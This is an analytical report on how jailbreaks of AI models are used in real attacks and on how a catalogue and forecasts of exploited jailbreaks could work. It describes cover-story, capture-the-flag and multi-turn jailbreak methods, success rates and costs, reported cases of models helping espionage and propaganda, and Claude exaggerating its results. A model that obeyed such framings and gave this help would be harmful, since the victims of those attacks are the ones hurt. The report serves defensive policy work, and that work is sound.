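Anthropic says the group's operators had to convince Claude to take part, which suggests that an open request for help with espionage would have failed. But many of the small tasks looked legitimate on their own, so Claude might have done some of them without the false story. Anthropic doesn't report testing this by giving the same model the tasks without the story. The group also relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, so it could probably have carried out some of the attacks without Claude, given more people and time.

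Even when jailbroken, Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes produced passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. A log in which Claude reports a successful break-in is therefore weak evidence that one took place, and a provider needs confirmation from the victim.

Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities, who may have been able to compare its findings with their own records. The public report contains no internet addresses, malware samples or other traces that an independent researcher could look for, and readers have no independent confirmation of its account. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it can't say what the group did with other models. CISA accepts a software maker's word that attackers have exploited its product, and by that standard Anthropic's account might be enough.

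### Harm without a known jailbreak

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes more details that outsiders can check. One French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform. A Russian espionage group copied emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

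Anthropic published addresses or domains that the attackers used in several cases. Microsoft had separately described how the Russian group attacked people through hotel Wi-Fi. WDBO says Anthropic's report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. These details make the harm easier to confirm than in the GTG-1002 campaign, but Anthropic does not name a jailbreak in its accounts of the cyber cases. Attackers may not need one for many tasks, such as debugging code or searching a large set of files, because legitimate programmers ask for the same help.

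One of Anthropic's influence cases comes closer. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to run a propaganda operation through a local radio station, and had it score the staff's articles partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator kept it under a neutral label, and Claude continued to help. This sequence is useful evidence, but it would count as a jailbreak only if Anthropic's safeguards were meant to block that kind of scoring, and Claude's warning doesn't prove that they were. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Anthropic does not say whether Claude then supplied the accusations it had refused to write.

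OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 describes harm that probably didn't require a jailbreak. Russian operators posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities featuring a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one of these events, and after Polish coverage, a member of the European Parliament called for an entry ban on the nationalist's supporters. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). An Iranian operation used it to edit articles and pitch them to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles under invented names.

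Neither KJZZ nor CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) mentions a jailbreak. Writing a progress report or improving an article is ordinary work for a chatbot. Outsiders can find the published articles and the press coverage from Peru. But OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it banned, and it could not confirm everything the operators claimed. The Russians had asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for. An AI provider that treated such claims in its logs as proof of harm would overstate what the attackers had achieved.

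OpenAI's earlier reports raise the same difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. CyberScoop found that most of the activity in the October report sped up or scaled up familiar hacking methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages in more natural English. A safeguard can hardly tell a friendly message about golf from the start of a scam unless the user reveals the plan. Counting all these networks as evidence of jailbreaks would greatly exaggerate how often attackers need one.

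### Traces in attack traffic

Sysdig, a cloud security company, found possible signs of jailbreaks in attacks on other software. *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026) describes attacks from ten internet addresses, mostly against programs that companies use to build or run AI services. The attackers tried to exploit known flaws, and one took a cloud access key and tried to run AI models with it.

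Many of the labels in the attackers' requests combined the name of the target program and the number of the flaw with "CTF", short for capture the flag, a type of legal hacking contest. Similar labels appeared in passwords and access key names, where a human attacker would gain nothing by adding them. Clark infers that the attackers told an AI coding assistant they wanted an exploit for a contest, and that the assistant copied wording from the request into the code. He thinks the contest story was a jailbreak that got the assistant to write code it would otherwise have refused to write.

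The labels make it plausible that an AI model wrote the code, but Clark could not see the prompts or tell which model the attackers had used. A model with weak safeguards might have written the same exploits without the story. Clark also found that the labels could mislead AI tools that analyse network traffic into treating an attack as harmless, so an attacker might have added them to fool defenders. He doubts this was their purpose, partly because the labels made no difference to how Sysdig classified the traffic.

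Clark may also overestimate how many attackers discovered the method independently. Two addresses that Sysdig tracks as separate operators sent several labels that matched character for character. He thinks the operators most likely arrived at these labels separately by giving AI models similar prompts. A shared tool seems at least as likely, because a model's wording usually varies between answers. If they shared a tool, the matching labels would be evidence of one jailbreak rather than two independent discoveries.

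Clark published the addresses and text patterns, so other companies can search their own traffic for them. Such a search could confirm the attacks, but confirming the jailbreak would require logs from the company whose model wrote the code. His article therefore has good evidence of attacks but only indirect evidence of a jailbreak. The GTG-1002 report describes the jailbreak but gives outsiders no way to trace the attacks.

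### What does it mean if nobody finds a jailbreak in use?

If a provider searches its logs for a particular jailbreak and finds nothing, how reassuring the result is depends on how many conversations the provider inspected and how often its detector catches that jailbreak.

Suppose attackers use the jailbreak in a share p of all conversations. The provider inspects n conversations chosen at random, and its detector catches a share d of the uses among them. Each inspected conversation then has a probability of p × d of producing a sighting. If the uses are independent of one another, the chance of no sightings at all is:

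`(1 − pd)ⁿ ≈ e^(−npd)`

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that happens when npd is about 3, which gives:

`upper bound on p ≈ 3 / (nd)`

If attackers used the jailbreak more often than this, the provider would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing nothing.

For example, a provider might inspect a million conversations with a detector that catches half of all uses. The bound is then 3 / (1,000,000 × 0.5), or six uses per million conversations. The table shows how the bound changes with the share of uses the detector catches, and what it would mean for a service that handles 100 million conversations a day. All the figures are invented.

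| Share of uses detected | Upper bound per million conversations | Possible uses per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 300 |
| 50% | 6 | 600 |
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But even inspecting a million conversations with a perfect detector would not rule out 300 uses a day, and a capable attacker may need only one.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. It did not say with the claim how many conversations it had inspected or what share of misuse it expected to catch, so readers can't estimate how much misuse it could have missed. Fable 5 had also been available for only about two of the nine months covered. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a full nine months without a sighting would have been.

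### Why the bound may be too low

**Attackers' conversations are not independent.** A single group may use a jailbreak thousands of times from a few accounts, as GTG-1002 did with its cover story. Suppose the million inspected conversations came from 20,000 accounts with 50 conversations each, and each account uses the jailbreak every time or never. If the detector also catches all of an account's uses or none, the provider has in effect made 20,000 observations. If it catches half of the accounts that use the jailbreak, the bound becomes 3 / (20,000 × 0.5), or 300 per million, which is 50 times the earlier figure.

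**Attackers try to avoid detection.** A provider can estimate d by planting test conversations in its logs and counting how many the detector finds. If the detector finds 100 of 200, d is about 50% for jailbreaks like the ones planted. For a new jailbreak, or an old one with enough words changed, d could be close to zero, and the formula would give no useful limit. Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 used about as many hacking methods as dozens of medium-risk accounts did, so counting an account's methods would not have singled it out either.

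The detector also needs to be separate from the safeguard. A successful jailbreak has already got past the classifier that was supposed to block it, so a provider that counts jailbreak attempts with the same classifier will see only the ones that failed. A second check can catch some of the others. GTG-1002's cover story worked at first, and Anthropic detected the group because the activity went on for so long, so a short attack might have escaped notice.

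**A provider can't search conversations that take place on other systems.** Attackers can run an open-weight model on their own machines or use another company's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. A search of one provider's logs therefore sets an upper limit on the rate for that provider only. If one conversation in ten took place on private systems, even a perfect search of the other nine could not by itself rule out an overall rate of 10%. The true rate would almost certainly be far lower, but showing that would require other evidence.

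Stolen access keys cause a similar problem inside a provider's own service. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. A provider that inspects established customers less closely would have a lower d for these conversations.

**Deleting logs leaves fewer conversations to inspect.** With only 100,000 of the million conversations left, the bound in the original example rises from six per million to 60 per million if the deletions were random. They may not be, because an attacker has good reason to choose a service that keeps no records. Also, a provider that keeps logs for 30 days and learns of a jailbreak in June can't check whether attackers were using it in March.

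## Could there be a catalogue of known exploited jailbreaks?

AI developers could build such a catalogue, but they would have to make each entry a dated set of test results and keep many of the working prompts private. CISA requires an identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy before it lists a software flaw. For jailbreaks, the identifier is the hardest of these to supply.

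The KEV catalogue already lists flaws in AI software, but these are not jailbreaks. On 2 September 2026 CISA added CVE-2026-59822, a flaw in LiteLLM, a program for serving AI models. According to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), an attacker could log in with a made-up access token and might then reach connected tools. The attacker doesn't have to get past a model's safeguards. The flaw suits the catalogue because LiteLLM comes in numbered versions, and installing the right one removes the flaw. Version 1.84.0 contains the fix, and federal agencies had two weeks to install it.

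### Would the CVE Program number jailbreaks?

KEV takes its identifiers from the CVE Program, so the simplest plan would be to give jailbreaks CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) do not rule this out. Under the rules, CNAs cannot base a decision solely on the fact that the technology is AI. The definition of a vulnerability also includes behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, which could describe a jailbreak.

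Under another rule, however, getting past a detection method that is "inherently imperfect" should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or was built with a specific flaw. A safety classifier is an imperfect detector, so this rule probably excludes most jailbreaks that get past one.

OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, explicitly excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them through other channels. It also says it will generally not assign numbers to problems on its own servers. This second rule would exclude most ChatGPT jailbreaks even if OpenAI dropped the first. However, when a supplier declines to assign a number to a problem that is already public, a body higher up in the CVE Program must decide whether a vulnerability exists, and can tell another organisation to assign the number.

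NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a jailbroken model is working as trained, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to catch the prompt. NVIDIA, which publishes its own models, would ask whether a CVE number helps users identify and fix a problem in one particular model or only describes a problem that all models have. That is a sensible question, and sometimes a number would help. A jailbreak that works on one version of one model, and stops working after a classifier update, is specific enough for a CVE number to be useful.

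The CVE Program has moved slowly on this. In January 2025 a working group was still trying to settle the program's position on AI, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October it had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and unsafe ways of loading model files. The group told the CVE Board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than the models themselves. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* reports that the program has since given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models discover in certain software. This authority does not cover ways of misusing the models.

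In practice, the boundary between prompt injection and jailbreaking is less clear. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page shows 29 CVE records for one type of prompt injection. A record from November 2026 concerns OpsTree REMS, a program with a built-in chat assistant. Logged-in users could tell the assistant to ignore its rules and make it reveal its hidden instructions. The record classifies this as prompt injection, but persuading an assistant to ignore its rules comes close to jailbreaking it. The problem qualified for a CVE number because it exposed confidential text in a named version of a named product. A jailbreak that makes a hosted model write malware doesn't expose confidential text and isn't tied to a named version of a product.

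A catalogue of jailbreaks would therefore probably need its own ID numbers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a wider category, the "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside what a model's designers intended. Jailbreaks fit that definition, but so do biased answers, and it does not help distinguish one jailbreak from another.

### When are two jailbreaks the same?

A catalogue might treat two jailbreaks as the same if they use the same wording or method, if they exploit the same weakness, or if one fix blocks both. The table shows the result of each test in four common situations.

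| Test | Paraphrase | Translation | Two methods combined | Model changed without notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | New entry | New entry | New entry | Same entry, even if the prompt has stopped working |
| Same method | Same entry | Same entry, unless translating is the method | Could belong under either method, or neither | Same entry, even if the method has stopped working |
| Same weakness | Probably the same | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, because the weakness may have gone |
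| Same fix | Same if the fix blocks it | New if the fix misses it | Same if the fix for one method also blocks the pair | Unknown until someone tests again |

Matching prompts to catalogue entries by their wording is easy to automate but nearly useless. Changing a few words can make a blocked prompt work again, so attackers could create new "jailbreaks" faster than anyone could catalogue them.

Grouping by method gives far fewer entries, and they last longer. Thal reports that people who submit jailbreaks to 0DIN reuse one technique across drugs, weapons and copyrighted text, and all of those would share an entry. Combined techniques are harder to group. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from an AI security non-profit, describes a test that combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Sixty techniques can form 1,770 pairs,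 plus many larger combinations. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models and counted 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them were built from the same 60 or so techniques, so a catalogue could describe Grok's result as 448 jailbreaks or as a few dozen methods.

Ideally, the catalogue would give each underlying weakness a number. Engineers traced the OpenSSH flaw to two specific design choices, but usually nobody can identify the part of a model that makes a particular story work as a jailbreak. A translated prompt might work for the same reason as the original, or because the classifier's training data had few examples in that language, and the two explanations can't be told apart from outside.

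The remaining option is to group jailbreaks by their fix, which developers can test. Under a similar rule in the CVE Program, two software problems should get separate numbers if each can be fixed independently, and one number if the assigning body is unsure. For jailbreaks, a developer would change its safeguard, rerun every known variant and group together the ones that stop working.

The test is awkward because the grouping depends on how broad the fix is. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 targets the behaviour in Amazon's report, so it may also block unrelated methods of getting that behaviour. A developer that blocked all questions about hacking would turn every cyber jailbreak into a single entry, and would make the model much less useful to honest users. It therefore seems best to group jailbreaks only if they share both a method and a fix. A paraphrase would stay in the original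 entry as long as the fix blocked it, but a translation that got past the fix would get its own number.

Numbering is also difficult when one jailbreak works on several developers' models. Under the CVE rules, products share a number only if they are known to share the vulnerable code. A jailbreak that worked on eight developers' separately trained models would then have up to eight numbers, and readers could easily miss that the method was the same. One number for the method, with a separate status for each model, would be clearer.

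### Success as a rate

A catalogue entry that records only that a jailbreak "works" leaves out most of what a reader needs, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A model may refuse a jailbreak nine times and comply on the tenth, whereas an affected OpenSSH server accepts an overlong password every time. The security company Zafran adds that a model's safety also depends on the data, tools and permissions around it.

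Any reported success rate needs a definition of what it counts. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, instead reports how often at least one of 15 attacks on a model succeeded. Its tests of prompt injection found rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for one of NVIDIA's open models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If each of the 15 attacks had the same independent chance of success, 2.3% overall would mean about 0.16% per attack.

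The calculation also works in the other direction. Suppose a fix blocks a jailbreak 99% of the time, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is:

`1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63`

A jailbreak that is blocked 99% of the time can still probably succeed within 100 attempts, so the entry should state the number of attempts. However, a developer may ban the account long before the hundredth attempt, and an answer that gets through may be of little use. Anthropic says that in the few cases where its new classifier misses the Amazon technique, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

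An entry should give the model, its version, the date of the test, and the version of the safeguard if the developer discloses it, because a system can change while its name stays the same. Fable 5 had the same name on 9 June and on 1 July 2026, but it came back with a new classifier. Anthropic announced that change, but a developer could make a smaller one without telling anyone. If two testers get different results and the entries have no dates, nobody can tell whether the testers disagree or tested different systems.

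### Three partial precedents

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC)'s *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a vulnerability note published in April, comes close to a public catalogue entry. Its number is VU#667211, with the suffixes .1 and .2 for the two jailbreaks. The first affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the second affected seven of the eight. Nearly the same wording worked on every affected service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems. It judged the jailbreaks to be low severity on their own.

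The note gives no CVE number, model versions, success rates or known attacks. CERT/CC says that various affected companies sent statements and changed their services, but the note includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek is listed as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, even though the company called the report a traditional jailbreak attack. DeepSeek seems to have meant that the report did not show an ordinary software vulnerability. The other six companies with an entry are listed as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks, although CERT/CC had notified four of them seven weeks before publication. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services but has no status. A reader in May 2025 could not have told from the note which services were still vulnerable to either jailbreak.

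MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, is more general. Its entry for jailbreaking as a technique lets analysts record that an incident involved a jailbreak. This helps them count incidents, but the entry doesn't specify which jailbreak the attacker used or whether it still works.

0DIN comes closest to solving the problem of retesting. It receives hundreds of submissions a month through its bounty programme and reports them to the affected developers. After a period of secrecy, it publishes some of them as "n-day probes", which anyone can run against a model to check whether an old jailbreak works again. Thal describes six, each of which worked on several leading models when its finder reported it. 0DIN's own scanner has more than 450 probes and can run them on a schedule, so it can detect unannounced changes in a model. But the n-day probes come from researchers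 seeking rewards, so they form a list of known jailbreaks that doesn't show which ones attackers have used.

### Evidence and remedy

A jailbreak catalogue could copy an existing format for recording evidence of exploitation. GCVE, a vulnerability-numbering initiative, publishes several lists of exploited software flaws in one common form, including those of CISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and Previdian. An entry can record the type of evidence, such as a honeypot or an incident investigation, and how confident the publisher is. It can also say whether attackers only tried the exploit, succeeded, or are confirmed to have compromised a victim.

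GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* covered 3,135 flaws on 26 September 2026, of which CISA listed 1,726. For 58% of the flaws, none of the publishers had observed exploitation first-hand, and all the evidence came from reports by vendors or others. Agreement between the lists can also be misleading. When two or more of them included a flaw, they gave it the same date 49% of the time, often because one had copied the other. Both problems would be worse for a jailbreak catalogue, because the developer's logs are normally the only first-hand evidence, and lists that agree may all be repeating the same developer's report.

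The best-documented attack meets only some of the requirements for a catalogue entry. Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign is fairly strong evidence of exploitation, but Anthropic published neither the exact wording of the group's cover story nor a test showing that a later safeguard blocks it. The entry would have to be something like "claims to be a security tester", which also describes many honest customers. By contrast, Amazon's technique for Fable 5 has a known fix with a measured success rate, but there is no public evidence that an attacker ever used it.

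Users of a hosted model have no patch to install, so a jailbreak entry would be useful mainly to other developers, who could test the same method on their own systems. Companies that run open-weight models could also respond to an entry, for example by adding a filter or switching to another model.

The remedy field should record how well the fix works and its side effects. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, and another developer would want to know that before copying it. By the formula for searches that find nothing, testers need about 300 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that a jailbreak now succeeds less than 1% of the time.

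KEV leaves out flaws that have no remedy. Applying the same rule to a private catalogue of jailbreaks would be a mistake, because the jailbreaks with no remedy are the ones other developers most need to know about. The case for leaving them out is much stronger in a public catalogue.

### Who would keep the catalogue?

A public list would let researchers and customers check developers' claims. It wouldn't need a single owner. Developers, researchers and public bodies could each publish a list in a shared format, as GCVE's publishers do, and readers could compare the lists to see what each had missed. This works for software because every list uses CVE numbers. It would fail for jailbreaks until publishers agreed on when two entries describe the same jailbreak.

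A restricted exchange among developers could include the prompts themselves, so members could test their own models the same day. The Frontier Model Forum is the natural host. It announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and its rating framework would give them common terms for severity. However, outsiders could not tell what members had withheld. Each developer would also have to give its competitors evidence of its own failures, and developers outside the Forum might get no warning.

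The third option is a government body. CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from many developers, share the results within the government, and authorise public disclosure. This would provide the independent testing that was missing in the Fable 5 dispute. CAISI has since tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, so it already does some of this work.

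Developers have reason to be wary of this arrangement. A developer that fears another round of export controls may avoid looking hard for jailbreaks, or argue that what it found was not a jailbreak. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might want a working jailbreak of a foreign model to stay unfixed. And if researchers needed authorisation to publish, outside pressure would no longer reliably push developers to fix problems, which may suit some developers but not their users.

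The US executive order of 2 June 2026 creates an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which could be another place to host the catalogue. Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse, notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and share its new safeguards for testing. Anthropic did not say that the clearinghouse would accept jailbreaks, and the name suggests a body for software flaws. The security company Palo Alto Networks favours an information-sharing centre for AI, like those that banks and power companies use, and wants standards for AI vulnerabilities built into the CVE Program.

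All of these plans need someone to receive the reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI companies had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. Jailbreaks were among the problems that companies rarely accepted. AI Frontiers argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. A neutral intake desk might provide one, which a catalogue alone would not.

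A developers' exchange could hold the prompts, CAISI or a similar body could rerun the tests, and a short public entry could follow each fix. This combination looks more workable than any of the three alone, because developers would get the detail quickly and someone other than a competitor would check it.

### Would an entry advertise the jailbreak?

The main objection to a catalogue is that attackers would learn from each entry that a method works and that real attackers have found it worth using. The usual reply is that the entry can leave out the prompt. Software security already does something similar. The CVE Program requires every numbered vulnerability to become public but lets organisations restrict access to further details, and a KEV entry contains no exploit code.

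This reply is weaker for jailbreaks than for software. Someone who reads that LiteLLM has an authentication flaw still has to find it and write an exploit. A jailbreak and its description are written in the same language, so a clear summary can give away most of the method. CERT/CC withheld the full prompts from VU#667211, but its short account of each jailbreak would give a patient reader a good start on recreating it. A safe public description has to be vaguer than that, which also makes it less useful to defenders.

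How much an entry would help an attacker depends on the model. FAR.AI estimates that its method found a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for about $58 and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278, and an attacker who can do that hardly needs a catalogue. The same search found nothing on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200, so a working prompt for either could save an attacker a lot. The search used only basic, public techniques, and skilled testers can do better. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Even so, secrecy matters most for the models with the strongest safeguards.

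The timing of an entry matters as much as its wording, because an entry that lists a model as still affected points attackers to that model even without describing the jailbreak. The catalogue should therefore publish an entry only once the fix is in place on the models it names. Once a jailbreak has stopped working on every model that matters, publishing the prompt may do more good than harm, as 0DIN's probes suggest, though old prompts can work again after small changes.

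### A sample entry

The entry below is invented, including the models and figures. The public would see the middle column, and members of the exchange would see both.

| Field | Public entry | Restricted addition |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | KEJ-2027-014.1 | None |
| Method | Role-play over several messages | Full conversations |
| Behaviour released | Writing exploit code | The 20 test requests |
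| System tested | Model A 3.2 with the classifier of 1 February | Internal build number |
| Success before the fix | 62 of 200 attempts on 4 March (31%) | Transcripts and grading rules |
| Exploitation | An attacker succeeded on 20 February | Accounts involved and other traces |
| Source of evidence | Developer's logs, with no outside confirmation | Contact for the investigating team |
| Remedy | New classifier on 9 March | What the classifier looks for |
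| Success after the fix | 1 of 400 attempts on 10 March (0.25%) | Transcript of the one success |
| Cost of the fix | Blocks a further 0.3% of harmless coding requests | Examples of those requests |
| Other models | Model B: 0 of 200 attempts on 11 March | Model C: tests under way |
| Variants | Fix covers 50 paraphrases, others under review | A translation still works in 18 of 400 attempts |
| Next test | 10 April | None |

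The suffix .1 follows CERT/CC's practice. The translation gets past the fix, so it will become KEJ-2027-014.2, but the public entry won't mention it until Model A's developer has blocked it. A customer who reads only the middle column will therefore think the problem is closer to solved than it is. The phrase "Others under review" is a compromise. If it appeared only when a variant still worked, attackers would soon learn what it meant, so it is safest to print it in every entry.

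In the tests after the fix, one success in 400 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, and Model B's zero successes are consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%. Both limits apply only to the prompts the testers tried, on those dates.

Exploitation began on 20 February, and the public entry could not appear before 10 March, the day the developer tested its fix. Members of the exchange could have had the prompt by 4 March. If Model A were open-weight, the new classifier would protect only the developer's own service. Whoever wrote the entry would then have to list in the remedy field what everyone else should install, or write that no remedy was available to them.

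## Could the future use of a jailbreak be predicted?

Experts could probably make rough forecasts of which jailbreaks attackers will use. A statistical model like EPSS is unlikely to work yet because there are too few past cases to train it on. EPSS was trained on thousands of flaws that attackers had exploited, while public reports link attackers to an identifiable jailbreak in only a handful of cases.

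### What would the predictor forecast?

EPSS estimates the chance that someone will record an attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A jailbreak predictor could estimate the chance that an attacker will use a particular method on a particular model to cause harm in the next 90 days.

A prediction system would score each pairing of a jailbreak method with a model, because a method that works on one model may fail on another. Scoring individual prompts would be useless, since changing a few words produces a new prompt with no history. When the developer updates the model's safeguards, the pair would keep its catalogue number and get a new score.

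"For harm" means against a real target, so a successful jailbreak alone would not count. Developers should also record failed attempts, as a separate and more common event. The forecast window is longer than the 30 days used in EPSS because harmful use is rare and few cases would occur in that time. A developer that can change a classifier in days might still prefer a shorter window.

Most labels would come from providers' logs and incident investigations. Evidence of use can surface months late, so labelling should wait perhaps another six months. Each pair would then get one of three labels: used, searched for and not found, or not searched for. If the developer recorded unsearched pairs as "not used", the model would learn to treat a lack of searching as evidence that a jailbreak won't be used.

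| Candidate input | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Dates when the method and a working prompt became public | Developers may block a prompt because it is public |
| Effort to reproduce | Hours or dollars a tester needs to recreate it | Attackers have different tools and skills |
| Success rate | Share of test requests that get a useful answer | Graders may count useless answers |
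| Transfer | Number of developers whose models it affects | An attacker may need only one model |
| Capability gain | The Frontier Model Forum's score from 0 to 3 | It falls when a better tool appears |
| Attackers' interest | Criminal forum posts, or past misuse of the same kind | Capable groups don't advertise |

Reported jailbreaks are also a skewed sample. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* requires a method to affect at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, which the bounty programme considers too willing to break content rules. A predictor trained on the programme's submissions would have few examples of jailbreaks that work only on those models, although attackers might well choose the easiest model available.

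### Working, being found and being used

For an attacker to use a jailbreak for harm, the attacker has to find it, decide to use it, and get it to work. The overall chance is the product of the three:

`P(harmful use) = P(found) × P(tried for harm, if found) × P(works, if tried)`

Suppose one jailbreak works 90% of the time, but an attacker has only a 1% chance of finding it. Another works 30% of the time, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding it. If attackers who find either one have a 20% chance of trying it for harm, an attacker has a 0.18% chance of finding the first and using it successfully for harm, and a 3% chance for the second, so the less reliable jailbreak is about 17 times as likely to cause harm.

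Benchmarks measure only whether a jailbreak works. The tester already has the prompt and always sends it, so the result doesn't depend on whether an attacker would find the prompt or want to use it.

Even an attack's success rate is hard to measure. In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) regraded five well-known attacks by splitting each harmful question into parts and checking the answer to each part. One attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 93% to 69%. For every attack, at most a quarter of the successes were complete answers, and the rest were partial.

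An attack's success rate also depends on the length of the conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 closed models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with a single message and 73% over several. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single messages but had the lowest rate of any model in longer conversations, about 8%. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved its multi-message rate of 88%. A predictor that uses success rates as an input would need to know which of these tests produced each one.

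### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, an AI security non-profit, has measured how hard jailbreaks are to find. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together 500 more.

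The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. Combinations that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 other requests, and those that passed again went on to all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

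| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

On Grok, 6.3% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. Someone who knows the field would therefore need far fewer tries than the $58 figure implies.

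The dollar figures depend heavily on how the researchers calculate them. The averages in the table divide the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok's cyber area alone. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, tests each candidate on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. They estimate that this attacker would spend $206 in the same area, or $954 without the eight-request test. Grok stayed the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every setting they tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures.

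The researchers are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak of this kind, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. Even after a thousand random combinations fail, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, by the same arithmetic as for log searches that find nothing. With 100 million combinations, that could be 300,000 working jailbreaks. AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol has obtained help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust to the model's replies. These methods cost more to run but tend to do better against strong safeguards.

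The automatic grader may also have missed some jailbreaks. Compared with human graders, it missed 23.6% of successful answers overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed them evenly across jailbreaks, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would have scored about 67% and failed the 75% test. The misses can't be entirely even, because FAR.AI counted ten biological jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3. But they may partly explain why random search found no biological jailbreaks on any of the four models in the table.

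Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Their prices cover only the use of the models and assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. They also chose the harmful requests themselves, so the results can't show which jailbreaks real attackers would want.

The time it takes to find a jailbreak is another measure of difficulty. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that finding one took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. On some models, the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A predictor that relied on a six-month-old measurement could therefore be badly wrong.

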